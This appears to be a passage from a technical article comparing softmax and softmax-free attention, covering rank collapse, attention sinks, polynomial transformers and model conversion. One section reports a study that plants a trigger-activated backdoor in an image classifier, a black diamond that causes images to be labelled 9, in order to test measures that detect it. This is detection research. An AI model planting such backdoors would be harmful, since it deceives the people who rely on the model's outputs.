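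*Physics of Language Models* (2026) predicts that hybrids will still need some attention, because linear layers are far slower to learn to recall information from more than a few hundred tokens back. The paper expresses doubt that even much longer training would let linear layers replace attention beyond a few thousand tokens. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's copying experiments, further training on longer passages brought DeltaNet to 98% accuracy at 16,384 tokens, which shows that this distance is not a hard limit. But training directly on copying also cut the model's accuracy on text it had not seen earlier in the context from 49% to 22%.

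## Repeated mixing and the option to ignore the input

Softmax weights sum to one, so raising one lowers the others. This helps a head select a token but has two side effects. Each layer replaces every token with a weighted average of tokens, so many layers can make them all alike. A head with nothing useful to read must still put its weight somewhere, often on the first token in trained models. Raw scores have no fixed total, so softmax-free attention behaves differently in both cases.

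### Rank collapse

Consensus is the state in which all token vectors are equal, and contrast is how far they differ from their mean. In 2021, Dong and colleagues proved that a stack of softmax attention layers without residual connections or feedforward layers rapidly loses contrast. This is called rank collapse because the matrix whose rows are the tokens approaches rank one. Lapenna, Fioresi and Gharesifard (2026) explain in *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* that contrast falls doubly exponentially with depth, whereas a product of independent averaging matrices normally gives only exponential decay.

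Linearised softmax shows where the extra speed comes from. Its output is $V(\bar x + \hat\Gamma U x_i)$, so one layer turns the deviation $x_i - \bar x$ into

$$V\hat\Gamma U(x_i - \bar x).$$

The covariance $\hat\Gamma$ contains products of two deviations, and multiplying it by $x_i - \bar x$ adds a third. Each layer therefore cubes the contrast, up to a constant. If that constant is one, a contrast of 0.1 falls to $10^{-3}$, $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-27}$ in three layers. As tokens become more alike, so do their scores, so the weights become more even and the next layer mixes the tokens more thoroughly.

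The cubic rule applies only when scores are close together. Suppose two tokens start at 1 and −1, with $V = 1$ and $U = u$. Each softmax layer then multiplies the contrast $c$ by $\tanh(uc^2)$. For $u = 1$, the contrast after one to four layers is 0.76, 0.40, 0.06 and 0.0002. For $u = 5$, each token at first puts almost all its weight on itself, and the contrast takes more than 600 layers to collapse.

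*On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) proves that contrast still decays at least exponentially if the query and key matrices and the products of the value matrices stay bounded. The rate in this bound depends on the smallest weight $\epsilon$ that any permitted token receives, so more sharply focused attention allows slower decay.

Their result also covers masks. The proof by Dong and colleagues does not, because it uses shift invariance and requires every token to attend to every other. Wu and colleagues require only one token that all others can attend to, directly or through intermediate layers. With a causal mask, this is the first token. It attends only to itself, so with identity values it never changes, and all later tokens converge to it. If each token can attend only to a few neighbours, information from the common token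 takes several layers to reach the rest. For a delay of $r$ layers, the bound on the contrast shrinks by a factor of $(1-\epsilon^r)^{1/r}$ per layer, which suggests that local attention slows the collapse.

Residual connections slow this convergence much more. When tokens are near consensus and the value matrix is the identity, adding the old token to the attention output doubles the mean but leaves the contrast about the same. The contrast relative to the mean therefore halves in each layer, which is far slower than cubing. Dong and colleagues found residual connections crucial, and Lapenna and colleagues confirmed this in text and image classifiers.

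Layer normalisation can prevent tokens from collapsing to one point, depending on the value matrices. The version theorists usually study rescales each token to a fixed length. Dong and colleagues suspected that it makes no difference to collapse. Wu and colleagues prove that tokens converge exponentially to one point if the value matrices preserve lengths and angles, the initial tokens are linearly independent, and the mask lets information flow between all tokens. With other value matrices, they construct stacks of layers whose tokens can settle into states of any rank from one to full. Collapse proved for identity value matrices may therefore not occur in a trained model.

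### The same calculation without softmax

We can compare the two forms on the tokens $m + \varepsilon z$ and $m - \varepsilon z$, with the value matrix set to the identity. Konda expanded the softmax output for small $\varepsilon$ to recover the weights of deep stacks, and the same expansion shows how softmax attention changes the contrast between the two tokens. In the softmax-free form, the output is $CUx_i$, where $C = mm^\top + \varepsilon^2 zz^\top$ is the second moment of the tokens.

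| | Softmax, to leading order | Softmax-free, divided by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the two outputs | $m + \varepsilon^2 (z^\top U m)\,z$ | $(m^\top U m)\,m + \varepsilon^2 (z^\top U m)\,z$ |
| Half their difference | $\varepsilon^3 (z^\top U z)\,z$ | $\varepsilon (m^\top U z)\,m + \varepsilon^3 (z^\top U z)\,z$ |

Both differences contain the same cubic term, which comes from the covariance. The softmax-free form has an extra term because it does not centre the scores. For small $\varepsilon$ the extra term is much larger than the cubic one, but it points along $m$ instead of $z$. The tokens remain different in length, but the original difference between them shrinks as fast as with softmax.

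If the tokens have mean zero, the additional term vanishes and both forms cube a small contrast. They differ when the contrast is larger. If two tokens start at 1 and −1, each softmax-free layer turns a contrast of $c$ into $uc^3$. With $u = 1$, the tokens never change, whereas softmax brings them together within a few layers. With $u = 5$, the contrast grows to 5, 625 and 1.2 billion in three layers, but softmax leaves it almost unchanged.

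At consensus, where every token equals $m$, softmax returns $m$, while the softmax-free form returns $(m^\top U m)\,m$. If $U$ is the identity, the softmax-free form cubes the length of $m$ in every layer, so after three layers a length of 1.1 becomes about 13 and a length of 0.9 becomes about 0.06. Adding a residual connection does not stabilize the length, which then grows from $r$ to $r + r^3$ in each layer. A length of 0.9 reaches about 217 after three layers, compared with 7.2 for softmax with the same residual connection.

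Rescaling the tokens would control their length, but they would still end up arranged differently than with softmax. With $U$ and $V$ equal to the identity, a softmax-free layer multiplies every token by the same matrix $C$, which stretches the tokens most in the directions where they are already largest. Apart from the factor $1/n$, the layer cubes the singular values of the token matrix. If the second singular value is half the first, the ratio of second to first falls to 0.125, 0.002 and $7 \times 10^{-9}$ in three layers. The tokens collapse to rank one doubly exponentially, as they do with softmax, but they end up on a line through the origin rather than at a single point.

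The numbers 1 and 2 are already on such a line. With $U = V = 1$, one layer with softmax turns them into 1.73 and 1.88, and after a second layer they differ by 0.0008. The softmax-free form turns them into 2.5 and 5, then 39 and 78, and the second remains twice the first at any depth. An analyst can therefore use a softmax-free stack to study the loss of rank, but not how quickly averaging makes tokens equal, because the stack does not average.

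### Clustering on a sphere

Geshkovski and colleagues model tokens as points moving on a sphere. The sphere represents layer normalisation, and the small time steps represent layers with residual connections. With the unnormalised exponential, the weights are symmetric and the tokens move along the gradient of the energy $E$.

Softmax divides the update of token $i$ by its own row total $Z_i$ instead of by $n$, which changes the token's speed but not its direction. Geshkovski and colleagues show that the softmax model also follows the gradient of the same energy if one measures the motion of token $i$ on a scale weighted by $Z_i$. The energy therefore rises in both models, and both have the same resting points.

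For tokens with at least three entries and identity query, key and value matrices, all tokens converge to a single point in both models from almost every starting position, for any $\beta$. If all tokens start within one open hemisphere, they converge exponentially. The proof of this second result uses only the positivity of the weights, so it covers both models and any fixed query and key matrices, as long as the value matrix is the identity.

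Two tokens are enough to show where this argument fails for raw scores. Let $\gamma = x_1^\top x_2$ be their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they coincide and −1 when they are opposite.

| Weights | Rate of change of $\gamma$ |
|---|---|
| Softmax | $\dfrac{2e^{\beta\gamma}}{e^\beta + e^{\beta\gamma}}\,(1-\gamma^2)$ |
| Unnormalised exponential | $e^{\beta\gamma}\,(1-\gamma^2)$ |
| Raw scores | $\beta\gamma\,(1-\gamma^2)$ |

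The first two rates are positive for all $\gamma$ between −1 and 1, so the tokens always approach each other. With raw scores, tokens more than 90 degrees apart have a negative score and move towards opposite points. The raw-score form can therefore predict two opposite clusters where both exponential forms predict one.

The two exponential forms also differ in speed. At $\beta = 4$, tokens that start at right angles take about 0.28 units of time to reach a similarity of 0.9 without the row total, and 8.4 units with softmax. Rescaling time by a constant doesn't remove this difference, because the row total grows as the tokens approach each other. A model without the row total can therefore predict where tokens end up, but not how many layers they need to get there.

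In simulations by Geshkovski and colleagues, tokens quickly formed a few clusters, which then merged much more slowly. A real transformer may therefore stop long before all its tokens merge. In the language model ALBERT XLarge v2, which uses the same weights in every layer, similarities between tokens gradually concentrated near 1 over 24 layers, and did so more strongly when the researchers extended the model to 48 layers.

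The guarantee of a single cluster also depends on having finitely many tokens. *Quantitative Clustering in Mean-Field Transformer Models* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies a continuous distribution of tokens with the unnormalised exponential. It proves that the tokens converge exponentially to one point if their initial mean is not zero and $\beta$ is below a threshold that depends on the starting distribution. At $\beta = 100$ or more, it finds an equilibrium that is not a single cluster.

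### Random value matrices

Setting the value matrices to the identity is a strong assumption, since transformers normally start training with a different random value matrix in each layer. In *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026) draw the value matrices at random and keep the query and key matrices fixed. They multiply each attention output by $1/\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the number of layers, so that the random effects neither vanish nor explode as $L$ grows.

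For two tokens with $d$ entries and $U$ proportional to the identity, they prove that the tokens end up either equal or exactly opposite. The opposite outcome has a positive probability only if

$$\cosh(2\beta) > d - 2.$$

This requires $\beta$ above 0.66 with four entries and above 1.38 with ten. The theorem holds for both softmax and the unnormalised exponential. In simulations with 40,000 runs per setting, a transition appeared near the predicted values. Opposite pairs also appeared with more than two tokens, but Fedorov and colleagues have no proof for that case.

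In a second model, the value matrix is the identity plus random noise, and the noise multiplies the whole attention output by one random number per layer. For the unnormalised exponential, Fedorov and colleagues prove that two tokens merge if the noise strength $\varepsilon$ satisfies $\varepsilon^2 < 2e^{-\beta}$ and become opposite if $\varepsilon^2 > 2e^{-\beta}$.

With the softmax row total included, the same stability calculation shows that merged tokens remain stable for $\varepsilon^2 < 2$, whatever $\beta$ is. Opposite tokens are stable for $\varepsilon^2 > 1 + e^{-2\beta}$, so between these values either outcome is possible. Without the row total, much less noise is enough to separate merged tokens. At $\beta = 4$, they become unstable at $\varepsilon^2 = 0.037$ instead of 2. This is because, near consensus, the unnormalised output is $e^\beta$ times as long as the softmax output,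 which multiplies the pull between the tokens by $e^\beta$ but the variance of the noise by $e^{2\beta}$. Replacing the row total by a constant therefore does much more harm here than in the model without noise.

### A head with nothing to do

Many attention heads are useful only for some inputs. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) cites a head in Gemma 7B that responds to apostrophes and otherwise attends to the start of the text. Another, in Llama 2-7B, is active on code but puts its weight on the first token when the input is ordinary prose. Both heads use the start of the text as an attention sink when they are inactive.

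Ran-Milo reduces this behaviour to a small task. Each sequence begins with a start token and contains one trigger token at a random position $j$. At the trigger, the model must output the average of tokens 2 to $j$, including the trigger. At every other position it must output zero. Three entries of each token vector mark the token as the start token, the trigger or an ordinary token. The other entries are random, except in the start token, where they are zero.

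A softmax head can solve this task by using the start token as a sink. Suppose the start token has a score of 10 for ordinary queries and −10 for the trigger, and all other scores are zero. Suppose also that the value matrix removes the start token's marker, so that token's value is zero. At position 16, an ordinary query then puts 99.93% of its weight on the start token, and the head's output is close to zero. The trigger puts almost no weight on the start token, so the head averages the values of the other tokens.

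Ran-Milo proves that every single-layer, single-head softmax model needs such a sink. For any minimum weight below 100%, if the worst-case error is small enough, the start token receives at least that much weight at all non-trigger positions, except on a small fraction of inputs. At the first position, the start token can attend only to itself and the correct output is zero, so the start token's value must be close to zero. When one ordinary token follows, the output must again be zero, and there is no other content to cancel that token's value. The head must therefore either give the token almost no weight or make its value almost zero. It cannot make the values of ordinary tokens zero in general, because the average at the trigger depends on their content, so it must put the weight on the start token instead.

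For a stack of single-head layers, the theorem guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some non-trigger position. The proof also works for other attention weights if their total never falls below a positive constant and adding a token never increases another token's weight. Row-normalised softplus meets these conditions. The unnormalised exponential does not, because all its weights can approach zero together, so having positive weights is not enough to force a sink.

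Without a fixed total, the task is easy. Ran-Milo's ReLU construction uses

$$U = (e_2 + e_3)\,e_2^\top, \qquad V = I,$$

where $e_2$ and $e_3$ pick out the markers for the trigger and for ordinary tokens. If the query is not the trigger, $e_2^\top x_i$ is zero and so are all its scores. If the query is the trigger, the start token has a score of 0 and every token from 2 to $j$ has a score of 1. Dividing by $j - 1$ gives the required average. For example, a trigger at position 4 gives weights of 0, 1/3, 1/3 and 1/3.

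The ReLU has no effect in this construction, because every score is either 0 or 1. Raw scores with the same divisor therefore also solve the task exactly, without a sink. The divisor must leave out the start token, since dividing by $j$ would multiply the correct output by $(j-1)/j$, which varies with the trigger's position. The divisor still depends only on position.

In Ran-Milo's experiments with sequences of 16 tokens, a trained single-layer softmax model put nearly all its attention weight on the start token at every non-trigger position. A ReLU model reached comparable accuracy with almost no weight on that token. Both patterns also appeared in models with two layers, two heads per layer and residual connections.

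The necessity theorems do not extend to several heads in one layer, because two softmax heads can cancel each other. Suppose two heads have opposite value matrices and, for ordinary queries, both average all tokens except the start token. Their outputs then add up to zero. At the trigger, one head continues to average while the other puts its weight on the start token, whose value is zero. This layer solves the task to any desired accuracy, with almost no weight on the start token at ordinary positions after the first. Ran-Milo's two-head models still developed sinks in all their heads, and a model with four layers and four heads per layer had sinks in many heads but not all. Training therefore tends to produce sinks in multi-head models even though the task does not require them.

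### Sinks with and without the row total

Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, tested the role of normalisation in models trained on ordinary text. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of the head's attention weight on average. By this measure, 99% of heads in LLaMA3-8B had a sink. Sinks were also common when the input was random tokens, so they do not depend on the first token's meaning.

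The table shows results for models with about 60 million parameters, excluding word embeddings. One of them uses ELU plus one, a smooth positive function that grows linearly for large scores. For models that don't divide by a row total, Gu and colleagues divided the absolute weights by their total afterward, only to measure the sink.

| Function applied to the score | Row total | Heads with a sink | Validation loss |
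|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (softmax) | Yes | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid | Yes | 30.2% | 3.74 |
| Sigmoid | No | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| ELU plus one | No | 0.8% | 3.69 |
| None (raw scores) | No | 0% | 3.99 |

The two sigmoid models are the clearest evidence because they differ only in whether the attention weights are divided by their row total. Removing this normalisation almost eliminated sinks and slightly lowered the loss. The raw-score model had no sinks either, but its loss was 0.26 higher than with softmax, or about 30% higher perplexity. Gu and colleagues found that sinks appear only after effective training, so the absence of sinks in a model that learned less well is weaker evidence about normalisation.

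The effect persisted at one billion parameters. With softmax, 45.1% of heads had a sink, compared with 2.5% for a sigmoid without division by the row total. The validation losses were 3.07 and 3.10 respectively, so avoiding sinks raised the loss only slightly at this size.

Another experiment kept softmax but gave each head a learned extra key with a value of zero. A head could then put weight on this key without adding anything to its output. In the models with 60 million parameters, the sink moved from the first token to the extra key, which 73% of heads used heavily, and the loss barely changed. When Gu and colleagues gave the extra key a large fixed value instead, sinks returned to the first token. This supports the idea that heads use sinks to avoid adding unwanted content. In LLaMA3-8B, the first token also has unusually small values, so heads can put weight on it while adding little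 to their output.

### Why the first token?

The need for a place to put weight does not explain why that place is usually the first token. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the causal mask. The first token attends only to itself, while later tokens average over more and more values. Averaging reduces variance, so the first token's attention output has much higher variance than those of later tokens.

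In Llama-2-7B, this difference strongly activates a few neurons in an early feedforward layer, which produce very large values in a few entries of the first token's vector. These entries then dominate that token's key in the next attention layer, where the sink appears.

Two interventions support this account. The token at index 10 became a sink when Li and colleagues prevented it from attending to earlier tokens, and also when they scaled up the deviation of its attention output from the mean. Scaling the whole output by the same factor did not make it a sink, so a larger norm alone was not the cause.

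Replacing softmax with a sigmoid suppressed sinks here as well. Li and colleagues attribute this to the first token no longer having exceptional variance, but a head whose weights don't have to sum to one also no longer needs a sink, so the experiment fits both explanations. They then kept softmax and rescaled each head's output to a standard size, which suppressed sinks and sped up training. This result also fits both explanations, because rescaling reduces the variance difference but also enlarges small outputs, so a head can no longer keep its output small by putting weight on a token with a tiny value vector.

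Softmax-free attention could help distinguish between the two explanations. If values are independent with mean zero and the scores are of similar size, dividing raw scores by the number of visible tokens makes the variance of the output fall with position, much as averaging does. Without the divisor, as in the raw-score model of Gu and colleagues, the variance rises with position. Neither version forces a head to distribute a fixed total, so a head in either version can output zero by setting its scores to zero. If sinks appeared only in the version with the divisor, this would therefore support the variance account.

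## Using the method on trained models, and testing the result

To apply softmax-free algebra to trained networks, an analyst can delete softmax from the equations of a model trained with it, fix that model's attention weights at their values for one input, or train a new model without softmax. These methods support different conclusions, but papers sometimes switch between them without saying so.

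### Deleting, freezing and retraining

Deleting softmax leaves the scores, which the trained model does compute, so statements about scores remain exact. Because $\ln(\alpha_{ij}/\alpha_{ik}) = s_{ij} - s_{ik}$, each part of a score has a definite effect on the weights. If a shared topic contributes 1.5 to a token's score, removing that contribution multiplies the token's weight relative to any other token's by $e^{-1.5}$, or about 0.22. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) also analyze scores in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*. They split the shared query-key space into interpretable low-rank parts, and a score is high when features of the query and the key align within such a part.

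The softmax-free form is less reliable for statements about a trained model's outputs. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 0 and −1, deleting softmax changes the output from 5.78 to 1, but the later layers of a trained model have learned to work with outputs computed with softmax. Engineers run into this problem when they convert trained models. *Taylor-Calibrate* (2026) reports that copying a model's attention matrices directly into Gated DeltaNet layers often leaves the model in a poor starting state, partly because the old matrices do not determine the new layers' decay and gates.

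Elhage and colleagues (2021) froze the softmax weights of small trained models, treating them as constants. An attention layer with constant weights is linear in the token vectors, so its output splits exactly into contributions from each token and each head. The split holds only for the input that produced the weights, and it leaves out any effect a token has through its own score. Suppose an edit to the third token in the example raises its value from 9 to 10 and its score from −1 to 0. The output rises by 0.04 with frozen weights and by 0.32 with recomputed weights. Freezing therefore shows what a head moved on one input, but not why those tokens got their weights or what the head would do on another input.

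Training a new model without softmax makes the algebra exact on every input. The conclusions are then about the new model, so applying them to a softmax model requires separate evidence that the two work alike.

### Transformers built from polynomials

Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, tested how much performance such a model gives up. The attention weight is the product of two scores, each with its own query and key matrices:

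$$\alpha_{ij} = (x_j^\top U_1 x_i)(x_j^\top U_2 x_i).$$

A token's weight is the product of its two scores, which is the squared score if $U_1 = U_2$. The weight has no exponential and is not divided by a row total, and it is negative when the two scores have opposite signs. Each score has degree two in the tokens and the value has degree one, so the output has degree five.

Riggs also replaced the feedforward layers. Many current models use SwiGLU layers, which apply two linear maps to a token, pass one result through a smooth nonlinear function, and multiply it entry by entry with the other. A bilinear layer leaves out the nonlinear function, so it is a polynomial of degree two.

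Riggs trained four models with about 500 million parameters on web text, one for each combination of the two kinds of attention and the two kinds of feedforward layer, and compared how much training each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. The choice of feedforward layer made almost no difference. The polynomial model needed about 4% more batches of data than the standard one.

Several caveats apply to the 4%. The second set of query and key matrices gave the models with polynomial attention about 10% more parameters. Riggs also normalised the queries and keys, which is not a polynomial operation, so the algebra does not cover a small part of the network. Riggs counted both kinds of attention as equally fast per step, although softmax ran much faster because it had an optimised GPU program. In models around the size of GPT-2 small, the polynomial versions did much worse than softmax. Riggs suspects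 that the training code was too closely tuned to softmax at that size, but has not run the search over settings that could confirm this. Overall, Riggs estimates that polynomial attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax.

Polynomial attention can take less compute than softmax attention on long texts. Reordering the sum makes its compute grow with $n d_k^3$, while that of softmax attention grows with $n^2 d_k$. The two are equal at $n = d_k^2$, which is 16,384 tokens when $d_k = 128$. Riggs gives 1,600 for this case, which seems to be a mistake. The rank of the weight matrix cannot exceed $d_k^2$, so polynomial attention starts to take less compute at the same length at which the rank limit starts to matter.

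These experiments measured only loss. Linear models with a good loss can still be poor at retrieval, so the result does not show that a product of two scores replaces everything softmax does.

### Reading a layer from its weights

A small loss of efficiency may be worth accepting if the weights become easier to interpret. Sharkey (2023), in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, proposed using bilinear layers to extend the framework of Elhage and colleagues from attention to feedforward layers. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, developed the idea into a practical method.

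Along any chosen output direction, a bilinear layer computes $x^\top Q x$, where the matrix $Q$ follows from the weights alone. Only the symmetric part of $Q$ affects the result, so one can write it in terms of orthogonal eigenvectors $v_i$ with real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

$$x^\top Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i (v_i \cdot x)^2.$$

Suppose an output should respond only when two features with strengths $a$ and $b$ are both present. The layer can compute their product, which splits into

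$$ab = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{a+b}{\sqrt 2}\right)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{a-b}{\sqrt 2}\right)^2.$$

The two terms cancel if only one feature is present, but if both are equally strong, the second term is zero and the first remains. A positive and a negative eigenvalue of similar size therefore indicate an "and" operation.

Pearce and colleagues found this signature in a six-layer language model trained on simple stories. One output feature, active on negations such as "not", combines a negation with features that would otherwise favour negative words, and makes positive words more likely instead. Its matrix has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. An approximation using only the two corresponding eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's true strength, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active. Pearce and colleagues picked this example by hand, but in a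 broader check on three language models, two eigenvectors were enough for a correlation above 0.75 for most features.

Pearce and colleagues also used a digit classifier's weights to find its weaknesses. They constructed patterns from the eigenvectors without running the network or training the patterns, and adding these patterns to images caused misclassifications.

For deeper models, the method depends partly on data. Someone has to choose the output directions, and Pearce and colleagues took them from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained on a model's activations to split them into features. Also, an eigenvector does not necessarily represent a single concept.

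Bilinear layers performed only slightly worse in these experiments. SwiGLU reached the same loss with 6% less data, but the difference disappeared when both trained for the same time. Pearce and colleagues also removed the nonlinear function from the feedforward layers of TinyLlama-1.1B, a model already trained on 3 trillion tokens. They phased it out over 120 million tokens and trained for another 280 million. The modified model's final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of an unmodified copy given the same extra training.

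### Comparing whole networks

Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, use polynomial networks to compare functions instead of weights. For two networks $A$ and $B$, they calculate

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[A(x)\cdot B(x)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|A(x)\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|B(x)\|^2}}$$

for standard Gaussian inputs. No sampling is necessary, because the average of a polynomial over a Gaussian follows from its coefficients. For example, the functions $x$ and $x^3$ have a similarity of $3/\sqrt{15}$, or 0.77. The similarity is 1 only if the two functions are equal up to a positive factor. Rescaling or reordering the weights in ways that leave the function unchanged therefore has no effect.

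Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues tested this on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a specific trigger activates. They continued training an image classifier on house numbers, adding a small black diamond to 10% of the images and labelling all of those 9. The trigger then worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. The table shows how clearly several measures separate the versions saved before the backdoor from those saved after it. Each number is the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them.

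| What the measure compares | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weights, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Whole functions | 0.24 |
| Functions for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

The last measure works best, but it requires knowing the trigger. An analyst would need a reason to compare the functions for the digit 9, though comparing all ten digits could provide one.

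The main objection to this line of work is that the number of polynomial terms grows rapidly with depth. With the product of two scores, $L$ attention layers have degree $5^L$, compared with $3^L$ for raw scores. For two tokens with two entries each, three layers allow 341,376 terms of the highest degree instead of 4,060. A commenter on Riggs's post mentioned that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had tried in 2022 to interpret ordinary networks by splitting them into terms of different degrees. Riggs agreed that the same approach would fail for polynomial transformers because of this growth.

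Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues avoid the problem by never writing out the terms. Their algorithm works through the two networks layer by layer and carries forward only a matrix of inner products between their features, so storage grows in proportion to depth. In a forum post also titled *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, they call the result a very tight approximation.

This answers the objection for measuring how much two networks differ, but not for finding out what the difference is. When the authors compared 101 saved versions of a two-layer polynomial transformer trained on text, their measure showed sharp transitions that other measures missed, but they did not investigate what the model had learned at those points. A commenter on the post pointed out that Gaussian inputs give a lot of weight to behaviour on random strings. The authors regard that as an advantage for detecting hidden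 behaviour, and suggest using a dataset's covariance for those interested in typical text.

### Replacing softmax in a trained language model

Engineers often convert trained softmax models to linear attention to save memory and computation. They usually train the new layers to imitate the old ones and then fine-tune the model. These methods keep more of softmax than raw scores do. Hedgehog replaces the exponential of the score with $\phi(q)^\top\phi(k)$. To compute $\phi$, a small learned network maps its input to a vector $u$, and $\phi$ contains the softmax of $u$ and the softmax of $-u$. The attention weights are still positive and sum to one. LoLCATs keeps ordinary softmax for the most recent tokens and uses linear attention for the older ones.

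Such conversions can work very well for short inputs. *Flexformer* (2026) reports that Hedgehog almost fully recovered the performance of RoBERTa, a 125-million-parameter language model, on the GLUE language-understanding tasks. The researchers converted the model separately for each task, using that task's own data.

Larger general-purpose models are harder to convert. *STILL* (Meng, Huo and colleagues, 2026) compared several conversions of Llama 3 8B. The paper's own method selects important older tokens for softmax and summarises the rest with linear attention.

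| Model | Average of five common-sense and science tests | MMLU (exam questions with four options) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.0 | 65.3 |
| Hedgehog | 58.8 | 24.2 |
| LoLCATs | 72.0 | 43.9 |
| STILL | 73.8 | 59.7 |

Hedgehog did no better than guessing on MMLU. LoLCATs lost only one point on the easier tests but more than 21 on MMLU, so a model can average well on easy tests and still be seriously damaged.

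The difference is larger for retrieval from long texts. The next table shows how often, in percent, converted versions of Llama 3.1 8B correctly found one fact in a text. The first row is for a model that can attend only to recent tokens.

| Model | 500 tokens | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent tokens only | 100 | 25.2 | 14.6 | 5.8 |
| LoLCATs | 100 | 65.6 | 24.6 | 8.8 |
| STILL | 100 | 99.6 | 89.0 | 86.2 |

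At 4,000 tokens, the linear part of LoLCATs improved retrieval by only three points over what the model could find among recent tokens. STILL kept the same number of tokens for softmax attention but chose them better. Meng and colleagues trained STILL on sequences of only 1,024 tokens, so training on short sequences does not by itself make retrieval fail at greater lengths.

Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, recovered retrieval in a model that keeps some softmax layers. They replaced 27 of the 36 attention layers in Qwen3-4B with Gated DeltaNet and left every fourth layer as softmax. After the usual imitation stages, they trained the converted model on continuations it generated, using the original model's output as the target for every token, so that it learned to recover from its own mistakes. Its average retrieval score was 100%, the same as the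 original's, on texts of up to 32,000 tokens. The best earlier conversion in their comparison kept 68% of its original's score, and two others, QRWKV6 and Llamba, kept less than 1%.

The model's average score in mathematical reasoning recovered only to 67.6%, compared with 81.1% for the original. The training method made a big difference. After 400 million tokens of this last stage, the model solved 33.3% of the problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, while a version trained for equally long on fixed texts solved 17.1%. Some of the poor results of earlier conversions may therefore be due to how they were trained rather than what the new layers can compute.

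These conversions are only indirect evidence for a softmax-free analysis. A successful conversion shows that another network can do the task, but retraining changes the weights, so the original network may do it differently. The success of Raje and colleagues is also weak evidence about linear layers on their own, because nine softmax layers remain.

### Changing one part of softmax at a time

Conversions change many things at once. Mongaras and Larson tested the parts of softmax separately by training new language models that differed only in their attention. Their models with the exponential and a rescaled output matched softmax at 300 million parameters. They also matched it at about 2 billion parameters and on sequences of 4,096 tokens instead of 1,024. The choice among three common ways of rescaling did not matter.

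They also tried replacing the row total with a learned gate, a number between zero and one that multiplies the output. This performed slightly worse than softmax. To limit sudden jumps in the loss, they had to divide by the number of tokens, cap the scores at 5 and limit the size of the gradients, but some instability remained.

One variant in the paper used the row total as usual to compute the output but treated it as a constant when computing gradients. For any given weights, this model computes the same function as softmax attention, yet it performed significantly worse. So an analysis that correctly describes what attention computes can still be wrong about how it learns.

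Stopping the power series at the tenth power was enough for Mongaras and Larson's models, but may not be enough for a model with larger scores. The truncated series gives 98.6% of $e^5$ but only 58% of $e^{10}$. When they applied ReLU or another positive function to the queries and keys before computing the scores, adding powers helped but never fully matched softmax. When they used cosine similarities, which cannot exceed one, as scores, the higher powers made no difference.

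These models trained on at most 3.7 billion tokens, in sequences of 1,024 tokens, and Mongaras and Larson compared all their models only on next-token prediction. The results are good evidence that the exponential matters more than the exact row total for next-token loss, but they do not settle which part matters for retrieval.

### Testing a conclusion on one head

Suppose an analyst has studied a head using linearised softmax and concluded that it averages its context, with a correction proportional to the strength of the query. For one query, the head sees 101 tokens:

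| Tokens | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 match | 5 | 10 |
| 50 others | 0.5 | 2 |
| 50 others | −0.5 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, but one can run the same six tests on the recorded scores and values of a real head.

**Spread and entropy.** The entropy of the softmax weights, $H = -\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\ln\alpha_{ij}$, suggests that the linear approximation is poor here, even though the scores have a standard deviation of only 0.70 and all the linearised weights are positive. The effective number of tokens that share the weight, $e^H$, is 14, compared with 101 for equal weights, because the match alone has 57% of the weight. For a long prompt with Gaussian scores of the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the effective number would be $n e^{-\sigma^2/2}$, or 79.

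The small-score expansion becomes unreliable as the standard deviation of the scores approaches 1. If the effective number of tokens is far below the Gaussian value, a few tokens stand out, and the linear limit for long Gaussian prompts does not apply either. One should check each head and query separately, since an average over heads can hide the failure. An attention sink also lowers the entropy, so one should repeat the measurement with the sink removed. The other tokens' weights, rescaled to sum to one, are still a softmax of their scores.

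On the same input, softmax gives an output of 6.31 and linearised softmax gives 2.03. The plain average of the values is 1.09, so the corrections to it are 5.22 and 0.94. The corrections should be compared rather than the outputs, which can look similar just because both contain the average. The conclusion fails if the error is as large as the linearised correction, and here it is more than four times as large. Dividing all scores by ten gives corrections of 0.106 and 0.094, so the analyst's description is roughly right for much weaker queries, but not for the one the head received.

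A test that restores the exponential and the row total needs at least two inputs, because on a single input, dividing by the row total only rescales the output. The second input here has one extra token, with a score of 5 and a value of 0, which competes with the matching token. The test uses softplus as a positive function without the exponential's steep growth.

| Weights | Original output | With a competitor | Change |
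|---|---|---|---|
| Linearised softmax | 2.03 | 1.95 | −4% |
| Softplus, divided by $n$ | 1.46 | 1.45 | −1% |
| Softplus, divided by row total | 1.91 | 1.79 | −6% |
| Exponential, divided by $n$ | 16.33 | 16.17 | −1% |
| Softmax | 6.31 | 4.03 | −36% |

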